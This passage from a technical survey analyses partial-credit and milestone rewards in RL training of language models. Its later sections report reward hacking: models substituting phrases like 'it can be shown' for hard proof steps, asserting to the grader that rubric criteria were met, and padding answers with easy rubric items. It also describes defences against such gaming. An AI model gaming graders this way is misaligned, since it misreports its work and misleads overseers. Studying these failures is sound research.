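Here r(y) is the output's reward and V is the average reward of the model's current outputs, so the term in brackets is the advantage. The probability appears in the formula because outputs the model writes more often contribute more to the update. A common partial solution can therefore gain more than a rare full one, even with a smaller advantage.

Suppose a model fails completely in 89.9% of attempts, writes a partial solution worth 0.4 in 10%, and writes a full solution worth 1 in 0.1%. The average reward is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.041.

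| Outcome | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.899 | 0 | −0.041 | −0.0369 |
| Partial solution | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.359 | +0.0359 |
| Full solution | 0.001 | 1 | +0.959 | +0.00096 |

The full solution has the largest advantage, but the model writes the partial solution 100 times as often, so the partial solution's logit rises about 37 times as fast.

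The full solution's probability rises at first, because failures become rarer. Solving the equations for this example shows that it climbs from 0.1% to about 0.17% while the partial solution grows to 50%. It then falls to about 0.04% by the time the partial solution reaches 99%, and to about 0.012% at its lowest. The model still comes to favor the full solution eventually, because that solution receives the highest reward. But its probability takes more than 25 times as long to reach one half as it would under an outcome reward, where it never falls.

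### An arbitrarily long delay

Shang and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that partial credit can delay training by any amount. Their task has one best output, one mediocre output and some bad ones. They compare a reward that gives the mediocre output partial credit with one that scores it as low as the bad outputs. Let p be the initial probability of the best output. The time needed to come close to the highest reward is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) with partial credit and at most proportional to p^(−1) without it, so the gap grows without limit as p approaches zero.

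The ratio between these bounds grows by only about 19% each time p falls by a factor of ten. But the real delay can grow much faster. In the three-outcome example, making the full solution ten times rarer at the start makes the actual ratio roughly ten times larger.

But the example does not meet the theorem's assumptions. In the detailed version of the theorem, bad outputs have a combined initial probability of at most 10%, so the model already writes the mediocre output almost nine times in ten. The theorem therefore applies to a model that is good at partial solutions. For a model that mostly fails, the delay has to be calculated directly, as above.

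Shang and colleagues also make three simplifications:

- The model has only one problem to solve, so learning on one problem cannot help or harm another.
- The model is a *linear softmax policy*. Each output has a fixed list of numbers, its features, and its logit is a weighted sum of them. Training changes only the weights.
- Every update uses the exact average over all possible outputs, including those that the model almost never writes.

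### Partial solutions that resemble full ones

The theorem also assumes that outputs have unrelated features, so reinforcing a partial solution doesn't make the full one more likely. This is a strange assumption for proofs, because an attempt that proves the first two lemmas and stops may share half its text with a full solution. Reinforcing that attempt should also make the shared half of the full solution more likely.

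Shang and colleagues analyse this case separately, measuring how closely two outputs are related by the inner product of their features, which is zero for unrelated outputs. If the partial and full solutions in the example have features of length 1 and an inner product of 0.5, half of the partial solution's push carries over to the full one. The full solution's logit rises at 0.00096 + 0.5 × 0.0359 ≈ 0.019, about 20 times faster than if the two were unrelated. With an inner product of −0.5, the logit falls at about 0.017.

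A negative inner product provably makes the delay longer and can prevent the model from ever reaching the best output. When the inner product is positive, partial credit does not necessarily hold the model back. If the partial and full solutions are extremely similar, the model may even need partial credit, because punishing the partial solution would also make the full one less likely.

By this reasoning, a milestone that starts a full solution is probably safe to reward, while one that replaces the hard part is riskier. In the problem about acquaintances, for example, a model that practices proving d(x) + d(y) ≤ n is practicing the start of the reference solution. If it instead practiced averaging over groups of three, which cannot lead to n²/4, it would become less likely to try another argument.

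The effect also depends on how similar the partial solutions are. The example treats them all as a single output with probability 0.1. If the model instead wrote 100 unrelated partial solutions with probability 0.001 each, each one's logit would rise at a rate of only 0.00036, more slowly than the full solution's. The effect is therefore strongest when the model has one standard way of earning partial credit, such as making the same easy reduction in every attempt.

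### What sampling changes

In the exact equations, the full solution contributes to every update, however rare it is. In practice, it contributes only when the model writes it. At a success rate of 0.001, about 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no full solution, so an outcome reward gives no signal in those groups. With partial credit, about 82% of the groups in the example contain at least one attempt that scores above zero, so they produce an update. The theorem includes the drawback of partial credit but not this benefit.

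The benefit of partial credit may not last. Once the model writes the partial solution 99% of the time, about 85% of groups consist of 16 partial solutions with the same score, so their advantages are all zero, as in an all-fail group. In the example, the chance that a group contains a full solution has meanwhile fallen from 1.6% to 0.6%, which makes these ties harder to break than the all-fail ties they replaced.

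Rapid early progress is therefore a poor predictor of how training will end. At the start of the example, the variance of the reward (a measure of how much attempts differ in score) is about 15 times higher with partial credit than with an outcome reward. Shang and colleagues note that in their theorem, too, the reward with higher initial variance leads to slower training, because the variance collapses once the model settles on the mediocre output.

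They also simulated a model with five possible outputs, using both exact and sampled updates. In both cases the model settled on the mediocre output for a time. But the best output started with a probability of 5% to 15%, so the model never had serious difficulty sampling it. The simulation therefore does not show which problem is worse when successes are rare.

### Experiments with two constraints

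Shang and colleagues then trained language models to follow two instructions at once. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same pair of constraints to each. One such pair requires the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO on groups of 96 attempts.

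When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the outcome reward could teach it both. When the model initially met the two constraints about equally often, either reward tended to work well. Shang and colleagues found the same pattern with two other small models.

The outcome reward was unreliable, though. In the experiment where partial credit taught the model only the easier constraint, the outcome reward taught it both constraints in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest. The result depended on whether the model wrote enough full successes in time. Even repeating a run with the same random seed could give a different result, because calculations on graphics processors vary slightly.

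Partial credit does not always hold a model back when one constraint starts out much easier than the other. Shang and colleagues tested two more pairs like this. One required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. The other required a response that started with a verb and counted from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. With partial credit, the model quickly learned both constraints in each pair. The outcome reward also worked for one pair but failed for the other. They report that the outcome reward often fails when the model almost never meets both constraints at the start.

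These results show that both kinds of failure occur, but not how often. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs and reported a selection as examples of typical behaviour. They also stopped training after 1,000 updates, so a model that had learned only the easier constraint might have learned the harder one with more training.

The task differs from proof writing because meeting one constraint usually does not help with the other. For example, starting with a verb does not help the model write an alphabetical sentence. Milestones in a proof often build on one another, which should make partial credit less likely to trap the model. But a hard olympiad problem often has easy early milestones and one difficult idea, and that kind of imbalance caused trouble in this task.

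### Equal points or a steep curve

If too much credit for common partial solutions draws a model toward them, one remedy is to give them less credit. The table shows how this changes the three-outcome example.

| Reward for the partial solution | How many times faster its logit rises than the full solution's |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37 |
| 0.143 (one point out of seven) | 13 |
| 0.05 | 4.4 |
| 0.012 | 1 |

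Even one point out of seven for a partial solution is far too much to prevent the effect. The full solution's logit would rise faster only if the partial solution earned less than about 0.012, or 0.09 points on the seven-point scale. But rewards this small also produce very small updates, and dividing by the standard deviation would undo the reduction in most groups. When full solutions are very rare, a large gap between the two rewards can therefore weaken the pull toward partial solutions, but removing it would also remove most of the signal.

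When there are several milestones, the designer can also choose how the credit rises from one to the next. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* for one problem from the 2025 AIME. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. Clay and colleagues used five milestones: setting up a correct approach such as factoring, finding the relations between x and y, applying the limits of −100 and 100, counting the solutions of one case, and subtracting the pair counted in both cases. A language model with 32 billion parameters judged which milestones each attempt had reached.

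They argue that giving every milestone the same number of points, such as 0.15, can create a *local optimum*, a strategy that small changes do not improve. A model that completes three steps and stops already receives a decent reward, so there is little incentive to risk continuing. They therefore gave the milestones 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 points, which they describe as an exponential curve.

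| Milestones reached | Total with equal points | Total with the steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Correct final answer | 1 | 1 |

One risk of continuing is that the attempt may hit the length limit. Clay and colleagues deduct 0.5 from an attempt that does not end with an answer in the required format, with a minimum score of zero. Suppose a model has reached three milestones. It can avoid the deduction by stopping to write any answer, or it can continue and either solve the problem or run out of space and score zero. With equal points, continuing raises the expected score only if it succeeds more than 45% of the time. With the steep curve, the threshold is 20%.

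The steep totals also roughly double with each milestone up to the fourth, just as the chance of finishing doubles with each completed step when every step succeeds half the time. The disadvantage is that early milestones earn very little, and they may be the only ones a weak model reaches.

### What one problem can show

Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this problem with each reward. They also trained two altered versions, one first trained on the correct answer and one first trained to avoid it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in 128 attempts.

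| Training | Ordinary model | Practised the answer | Trained to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 26.6 | 0 |
| Outcome reward | 10.2 | 85.9 | 0 |
| Milestone reward | 92.2 | 86.7 | 0 |

Milestones made a very large difference for the ordinary model but almost none for the model that already succeeded about a quarter of the time.

The third model got stuck when trained with the milestone reward. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most an attempt can earn without the correct answer, but it never solved the problem. An attempt could earn 0.6 by reaching all five milestones or by answering 118, the result of forgetting to subtract the shared pair. Partial credit alone did not cause the failure, since Clay and colleagues had deliberately suppressed the correct answer and the model did no better with the outcome reward.

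Clay and colleagues trained and tested on a single problem, which is very little evidence. The model could have learned this one solution, or just the number 117, without improving at anything else. They could also tailor the milestones and the special score for 118 to that problem, which would be hard to repeat for thousands of problems. They report no run with equal points, so the experiment does not test whether the steep curve helped.

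The poor result for the outcome reward is also puzzling, because a success rate of 3.9% is not especially low. Clay and colleagues also trained models to produce an exact film quotation. With an outcome reward, Qwen2-7B's success rate on that task rose from 3.5% to 99.9%, after little progress in the first 40 or so updates. A longer run on the AIME problem might also have done better.

Partial credit also held a model back in the quotation task. The partial reward depended on how few changes would turn the output into the target. For Qwen3-1.7B, which rarely succeeded at the task, this raised the final success rate from 10.0% to 48.8%. But when the same model had practised the quotation beforehand and already succeeded often, it produced the exact text slightly less often with partial credit than with an outcome reward. Clay and colleagues suggest that this was because close approximations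 already earned nearly full reward.

### Replacing partial credit during training

Those results suggest using partial credit while full solutions are very rare and removing it once they appear. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with programs instead of proofs. Its tasks come from a puzzle game in which a program accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept every robot whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

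Sun and colleagues compared three ways of training it:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Levels off after about 100 updates, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Share of tests passed, then an outcome reward | Nearly every puzzle solved |

Partial credit alone produced the expected plateau. A program that rejects everything, for instance, earns credit for every test whose tape should be rejected. After the switch to an outcome reward, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates. Then the model found a strategy that worked, and its success rate rose abruptly.

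The three-outcome example cannot explain such a large gain. Partial credit there raises the full solution's probability from 0.1% to 0.17% at best, so switching at the ideal moment would help only a little. Practising partly correct programs must have made correct ones much more likely, presumably because both need the same commands and techniques. Shang and colleagues describe this case with a positive inner product.

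Starting with partial credit does not always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, but the model never wrote a fully correct program. Switching to a reward for only fully correct programs would have left it with no training signal. On problems that the model could occasionally solve from the start, Sun and colleagues found that a short period of partial credit made later training faster and smoother.

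They suggest that marking schemes or proof checkers could play the same role in mathematics, but they did not test this. Shang and colleagues also consider rewards that change during training or between problems promising. VeriGate similarly varies its reward between groups, using step scores only when every attempt in a group fails. This rule would do little to prevent the attraction in the three-outcome example, because partial credit would still apply to nearly every group.

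Removing partial credit from all problems at once would also be mistimed for many of them. A training program could instead track each problem separately and reduce its partial credit as full solutions become more frequent. If the model's scores levelled off without any full solutions, the program would need another method, such as giving the model the opening of a solution, because removing partial credit would again leave a group in which every attempt fails.

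## How can a model collect milestone credit without progress?

The model in the previous section produced genuine partial solutions but settled for them. A model can also earn points for work that brings it no closer to a proof. This is *reward hacking*, or raising the measured reward without getting better at the task the reward is meant to measure. Weak graders make it easier, and so do some marking schemes, which human contestants also exploit.

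### Contestants who hunt for points

The olympiad coach Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance (2024) in *Against exploitable rubrics*, objects to marking schemes that divide a problem into parts and add up the points. He says that marking at the IMO and the USA Mathematical Olympiad used to be stricter and roughly followed this scale:

| Points | Work |
|---|---|
| 7 | Problem solved |
| 6 | A tiny slip that the contestant could repair |
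| 5 | A small gap or mistake that is not central |
| 2 | A lot of genuine progress |
| 1 | Significant, non-trivial progress |
| 0 | Busy work, special cases, a lot of writing |

The scale doesn't include scores of 3 or 4. On some two-part problems, a contestant got 2 points for solving either part and 7 for solving both. At the IMO, he increasingly sees schemes that divide the seven points between the parts. If the halves are worth 3 and 4 points, a contestant can score 7 by solving the 3-point half of one problem and the 4-point half of another, the same as for one complete solution. On the older scale, those two halves would earn 4 points in total.

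Under strict marking, the best plan is to solve as many problems as possible and hand in any partial work that results. vEnhance calls a scheme *exploitable* if knowing it encourages a contestant to depart from this plan. Someone who knows that "find all" problems split into two halves can go straight to the easier half. A beginner can work through n = 1 and n = 2 without intending to solve the problem. Even a strong contestant may decide that the last problem is out of reach and search it for easy points.

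vEnhance gives a geometry example in which two students, Alice and Bob, both see that coordinates could solve a problem in principle. Alice realises that the calculation is too long to finish and abandons it. Bob starts anyway, gets lost after five pages, and writes that the result follows by simplifying. By tradition, the IMO gives no points for unfinished coordinate solutions, and vEnhance thinks this is right because Alice showed better judgement. If Bob's pages could earn points, coaches would have to train students to write set-ups that they don't expect to finish.

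The usual argument for generous partial credit is that low scores discourage students who solve few problems. vEnhance grudgingly accepts this for the two easiest problems of the contest, but he would rather add another easy problem to each day, which would give weaker students a second chance to solve something completely. In training, easier problems are a less promising substitute for partial credit, since they did not enable models to solve the hard ones in the POPE experiments.

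A model in training never reads the marking schemes, but it may still learn what they tend to reward. vEnhance notes that his argument still works if a contestant has only seen 100 earlier schemes by the same author. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all of QED-Nano's schemes, so QED-Nano could learn that model's habits from its rewards in the same way. Some of those schemes are also generous by the older standard, under which 5 of 7 points meant a nearly complete solution. The scheme for the sequence problem gives 5 points before the attempt has shown that the sequence is periodic, though that may be fair if the earlier steps are the hard part.

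Returning to the older scale would deter a model less than it deters a contestant. A contestant who could solve a problem gives up 7 points by pursuing 1 easy point instead. When every attempt in a group fails, none earns 7 points, so the update can favour an attempt that earned 1 easy point.

### Repeating the same step

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe a well-known failure of reward shaping in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal, rewarding it for getting closer but not penalising it for moving away. The program learned to ride in circles near the start.

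Potential-based shaping would prevent this by subtracting points as the bicycle moved away from the goal. Another solution is to award points only when the bicycle gets closer to the goal than it has ever been, so repeating a lap adds no points.

Under PPM, proving the same lemma again earns no further credit. An ordinary marking scheme has the same protection if the grader awards each checkpoint's points only once. The protection is weaker if two items state the same fact in different words, because one proof could then earn credit for both.

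None of this helps if the grader misjudges whether the attempt reached the milestone. A simulator can measure the bicycle's distance from the goal exactly, but a grader has to judge a written argument, and the model can learn to write arguments that the grader accepts even when they don't reach the milestone.

### Stating the hard step without proving it

The clearest case from proof training is in *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a long training run for the M2 series of models from the Chinese company MiniMax. A single grader scored the proofs using a marking scheme, and for several hundred updates the training scores looked good. When the researchers examined the proofs more closely, they found phrases such as "it can be shown" and "after simplification" in place of the difficult steps. The rest of the text was correct and contained the terms that the scheme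 asked for, so the grader rarely detected the gaps.

MiniMax's companion blog post, *MaxProof*, reports how many proofs from the run scored at least 0.7 out of 1 with the training grader but at most 0.3 with an independent one.

| Measure | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| High training score, low independent score | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Length of the visible proof | 3,500 characters | 10,000 characters |
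| Proofs opening with "To prove" or "To solve" | about 80% | 10% |
| Proofs opening with "We are given" | 10% | 90% |

The model also settled on a fixed template of numbered steps ending in a "Verification" section, even for problems the template did not suit. A template or a longer proof is not necessarily a sign of gaming, since QED-Nano's outputs also grew during training while its benchmark scores rose. The first row of the table is stronger evidence, because it shows that badly overrated proofs became almost three times as common, though they were still a small minority. The figures do not show how many of those proofs skipped a hard step. MiniMax says only that such proofs "sometimes" scored too high, a weaker claim than the paper's.

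Graders make this mistake even with proofs by models that never trained against them. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader gave too much credit to some proofs with false central claims because it often treated such claims as true but insufficiently justified. In one case, Gemini's elaborate argument about paths could look like progress, as Bob's coordinates did, but Gemini never checked that the paths do not cross, which the proof required.

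Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a model learns to exploit such mistakes during training. Their tasks were questions in medicine and science, not proofs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 updates, they asked three leading models whether the trained model deserved credit for each criterion it had newly been marked as meeting. They counted a credit as false only if all three rejected it.

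| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini had looked much more accurate on the untrained model's answers, where only about 10% of its judgments in medicine were false credits. The two figures measure different things, because a random grading mistake also counts as new credit if it appears at one checkpoint but not the one before. Such mistakes could explain much of the stronger grader's steady rate, but not a rise during training. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its gains after update 200, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

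Mahmoud and colleagues had another model sort more than 53,000 false credits by cause. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several parts. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer never stated or for a claim without the required support. In the rest, the answer matched the criterion's topic but not its specific claim. All three mistakes have counterparts in grading proofs. A grader might accept a proof of one direction of an "if and only if" statement as a proof of both, infer a missing argument from its conclusion, or accept a lemma that resembles the required one but is weaker. The stronger grader made about one seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

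### Telling the grader that the work is done

A model can also write about its answer instead of giving one. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a model trained to answer science questions. The model first learned to imitate a larger model that could see the marking criteria and was told to maximise the score, and then went through reinforcement learning with the same kind of criteria.

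One task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The trained model wrote that it had presented the count and derived the distribution, that its argument was factual, and that its response met the rubric criteria. The excerpt contains no derivation, but the grader gave the response full marks. A model trained by a different method wrote out formulas for the same task and scored 0.648.

By update 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's responses and 1.7% of the second's. Wang and colleagues then had the same grader rescore the flagged responses, with an instruction to give no credit for mere claims of correctness. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's barely changed. So the grader could detect the trick when instructed to look for it.

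The second model had learned from the larger model's predictions for answers the second model had partly written, instead of copying finished ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the finished answers contained claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified. If so, imitation could have a similar effect on proof models. A system that checks its own work may end its proofs with a verdict on them. In one example from Qu and colleagues, QED-Nano, using DeepSeek's search procedure, ended a proof by rating it completely correct and giving it the top score. The prompt had asked for this assessment and the proof was correct, but a grader should not see such a verdict.

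### Easy points in place of the essential one

A reward that sums points can also encourage the wrong behaviour, even when every point is deserved, because a model can make up for missing the decisive step by completing minor ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* and many later methods add up points this way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the consequences for medical advice.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on detailed checklists, then measured its coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on checklists like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether an answer states clearly that a patient needs emergency care. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. One answer didn't advise calling an ambulance until more than 2,000 characters in.

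They also tested the reward before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same change as a harmless rewording caused. This shows that the reward itself favours answers that name many items, regardless of which model is being trained.

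Designers could run the same test on marking schemes for proofs by deleting the key lemma from a correct proof, or deleting only the lemma's proof, and checking how far the score falls. Under the scheme for the polynomial problem, the score should fall to 5 or less. If it stays near 7, the grader or the scheme needs correcting before training starts.

The medical result does not hold in every field. Two judge models that compared answers without seeing any criteria both preferred the untrained model's answers in medicine but the trained model's in writing and dialogue. They disagreed in science. The medical grading also relied on a model, rather than doctors, to apply the doctors' criteria. Proofs seem more like the medical case, since several correct but routine remarks cannot replace a missing lemma. However, adding up points is less risky in olympiad schemes, because they have far fewer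 items and cap the credit for minor ones.

### A review that found no clear gaming

Qu and colleagues looked for reward hacking in QED-Nano and found no clear evidence of it. They relied on the human check, in which an experienced member of their team found Gemini 3 Pro's grading only occasionally too generous. The evaluator also found QED-Nano's proofs more structured and explicit than those of other small models.

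The largest disagreement was over Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, where Gemini gave QED-Nano's proof 7 points and the evaluator gave it 0. QED-Nano, again with the search procedure, wrote a long coordinate proof that used one symbol for two different things and skipped a major calculation as "straightforward (though lengthy)". Qu and colleagues do not consider this deliberate gaming, because other models often tried similar approaches. The omission still resembles the skipped steps in the MiniMax run, and training would reinforce it if the training grader made the same mistake as Gemini. The search may also have contributed, since keeping proofs that pass its own checks can select for errors that are hard to see.

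Another disagreement came from the marking scheme. For Problem 1 of the same contest, the evaluator thought that Gemini had followed the scheme but that the scheme was too lenient, because it gave credit to a solution with the wrong answer.

The review is reassuring but limited. One person read a sample and checked the grading by Gemini, which scored the benchmarks. QED-Nano's training reward came from GPT-OSS-20B, so any exploits it learned would have targeted that grader. A reader would probably have noticed crude tricks such as empty claims of correctness, but detecting a slow rise in overrated proofs, like the one MiniMax measured, would require comparing scores throughout training.

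### Making points harder to collect

One defence is to group criteria so that they earn points only together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does this in a method called ProRubric, which divides a checklist into two to five groups. If q_i is 1 when an answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, the score for group k is the product of its q_i, so a single failure makes it zero. The reward is

R = (W_1 s_1 + … + W_K s_K) / (W_1 + … + W_K)

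where s_k is the score for group k and W_k is the total weight of its criteria.

This changes the incentive. For example, a group might have three criteria worth one point each, two easy and one hard. Suppose the model meets each easy criterion 90% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time, independently. If the points are summed, raising any one of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 points to the average score. If the criteria are grouped, the same increase adds 0.243 points for the hard criterion but only 0.0027 for an easy one.

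The drawback is that partial progress within a group earns no points. For example, the scheme for the polynomial problem could group the reduction with the pigeonhole step (3 points) and the consecutive zeros with the lemma (4 points).

| Attempt | Original scheme | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| A: examples and a quoted theorem | 0 | 0 |
| B: only the case k = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C: stops after the pigeonhole step | 3 | 3 |
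| D: completes three steps, mistake in the lemma | 5 | 3 |

The update would now treat C and D alike, although D is closer to a proof. Combining all four steps would bring back the outcome reward, along with groups in which every attempt fails.

In the medical experiments, ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering coverage, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Having the judge score the whole checklist at once, instead of item by item, recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, about as much as ProRubric did. Making answers 42% shorter did not help. Keeping the model closer to an earlier copy of itself helped only when the constraint was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

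*Caps* are a milder form of grouping, because minor steps still earn something. ProRubric adds a stricter *failure clause* to each group, which removes all of the group's points under a stated condition, such as when the response gives advice that delays urgent care. A similar clause for proofs could remove a lemma's points if its proof assumes the result. An ordinary deduction is weaker, because the model can earn the lost points back elsewhere. But caps and failure clauses work only if their author foresees the problem and the grader notices it. For example, a grader that accepts "it can be shown" as a proof of the lemma will not apply the cap for a missing lemma.

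### Making the grader harder to fool

Wang and colleagues had a separate grader quote the passage that earns each point, then checked that the passage occurs in the answer. This prevents credit for text that does not exist. In a proof, though, the quoted sentence may state the lemma without proving it. The grader would have to quote the argument for the lemma, which can run to a page, and judge whether it is valid.

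A stronger grader also helps, as the results with GPT-OSS-120B show, but it can't make up for a poor scheme. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained with that grader, judges preferred the trained model only if they saw the criteria, and otherwise preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

After the failure of the M2 run, MiniMax built a reward with four stages for its next model, M3:

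1. Fixed rules give zero to empty, endlessly repetitive or overlong outputs.
2. A strong model removes stock openings, step headings and "Verification" sections.
3. Three judges score what remains. Two use the marking scheme, and the third looks for errors without it.
4. The reward is the lowest of the three scores.

The second stage has a risk of its own, since a strong model that rewrites a proof might repair a gap and hide it from the judges. The fourth makes the reward *pessimistic*: an attempt gets a high score only if all three judges agree. It can change which attempt the update reinforces, as in this hypothetical pair:

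| Attempt | Judges' scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished proof with a false key step | 6, 5, 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Plain proof of two steps out of four | 3, 3, 2 | 2.7 | 2 |

Chen and colleagues accept that this rule will underrate some good proofs. They argue that overrating a bad proof is worse because the model learns to reproduce it, while underrating a good one usually just loses one example. If each judge independently had a 10% chance of overrating a given bad proof, all three would overrate it only 0.1% of the time. If each also had a 10% chance of underrating a given good proof, at least one would underrate it 27% of the time. MiniMax uses more than one model so that the judges are less likely to make the same mistakes.

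The argument is weaker for problems that the model almost never solves, where one lost example may be the only success in 1,000 attempts. Taking the lowest score also penalises proofs that the judges disagree about. If the judges' errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the lowest of three scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the correct score. Doubling the spread of the errors doubles this gap, so an unusual approach that the judges find hard to assess will score lower than a familiar one of equal merit.

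*AdvancedMathBench* applies the same idea to a single grader. A proof passes only if the grader accepts it in all eight separate readings, much like the rule of 16 judgments in NVIDIA's system.

MiniMax also discards any group whose scores are nearly equal, because small differences may be noise. This keeps arbitrary rankings out of the update, but it also removes groups in which every attempt made similar partial progress. The procedure noticeably slows training because several leading models have to read each proof. With a search over many candidate proofs, M3 scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO and 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Because of the search, these scores don't show how much the pessimistic reward contributed.

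### Counting full solutions separately

An average score can rise while the model gets worse at solving problems. Suppose a full solution earns seven points, and 10 of 100 attempts are full solutions while the rest earn nothing. The average is 0.7 points. If only 5 attempts are later full solutions but the other 95 earn two points each, the average rises to 2.25.

The training program should therefore record full solutions separately, and a grader not used for the reward should confirm them. MiniMax now monitors nine signals during training, including length, repeated templates, skipped steps and the gap between training and test scores. These can give early warning, but a model could change its style for good reasons, so someone still has to read some of the proofs.

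Mahmoud and colleagues propose another warning sign that does not require a second grader. They let the model write answers while it can see the marking criteria, then measure how probable those answers would be without the criteria. This probability should rise as the model learns what the criteria require. With the weak grader, the probability stopped rising partway through training, although the reward kept going up. For proofs, the criteria would give away much of the solution, so a rise in probability might partly reflect memorised solutions.

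Counting full solutions is least informative on the hardest problems. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a sample of 1,000 attempts will contain no full solution about 37% of the time. Confirming that the solve rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2% would take many thousands of attempts, and a strict grader would have to read all of them. Until full solutions become more common, the only practical check is to have people or stronger graders examine a sample of the milestones that earned credit.
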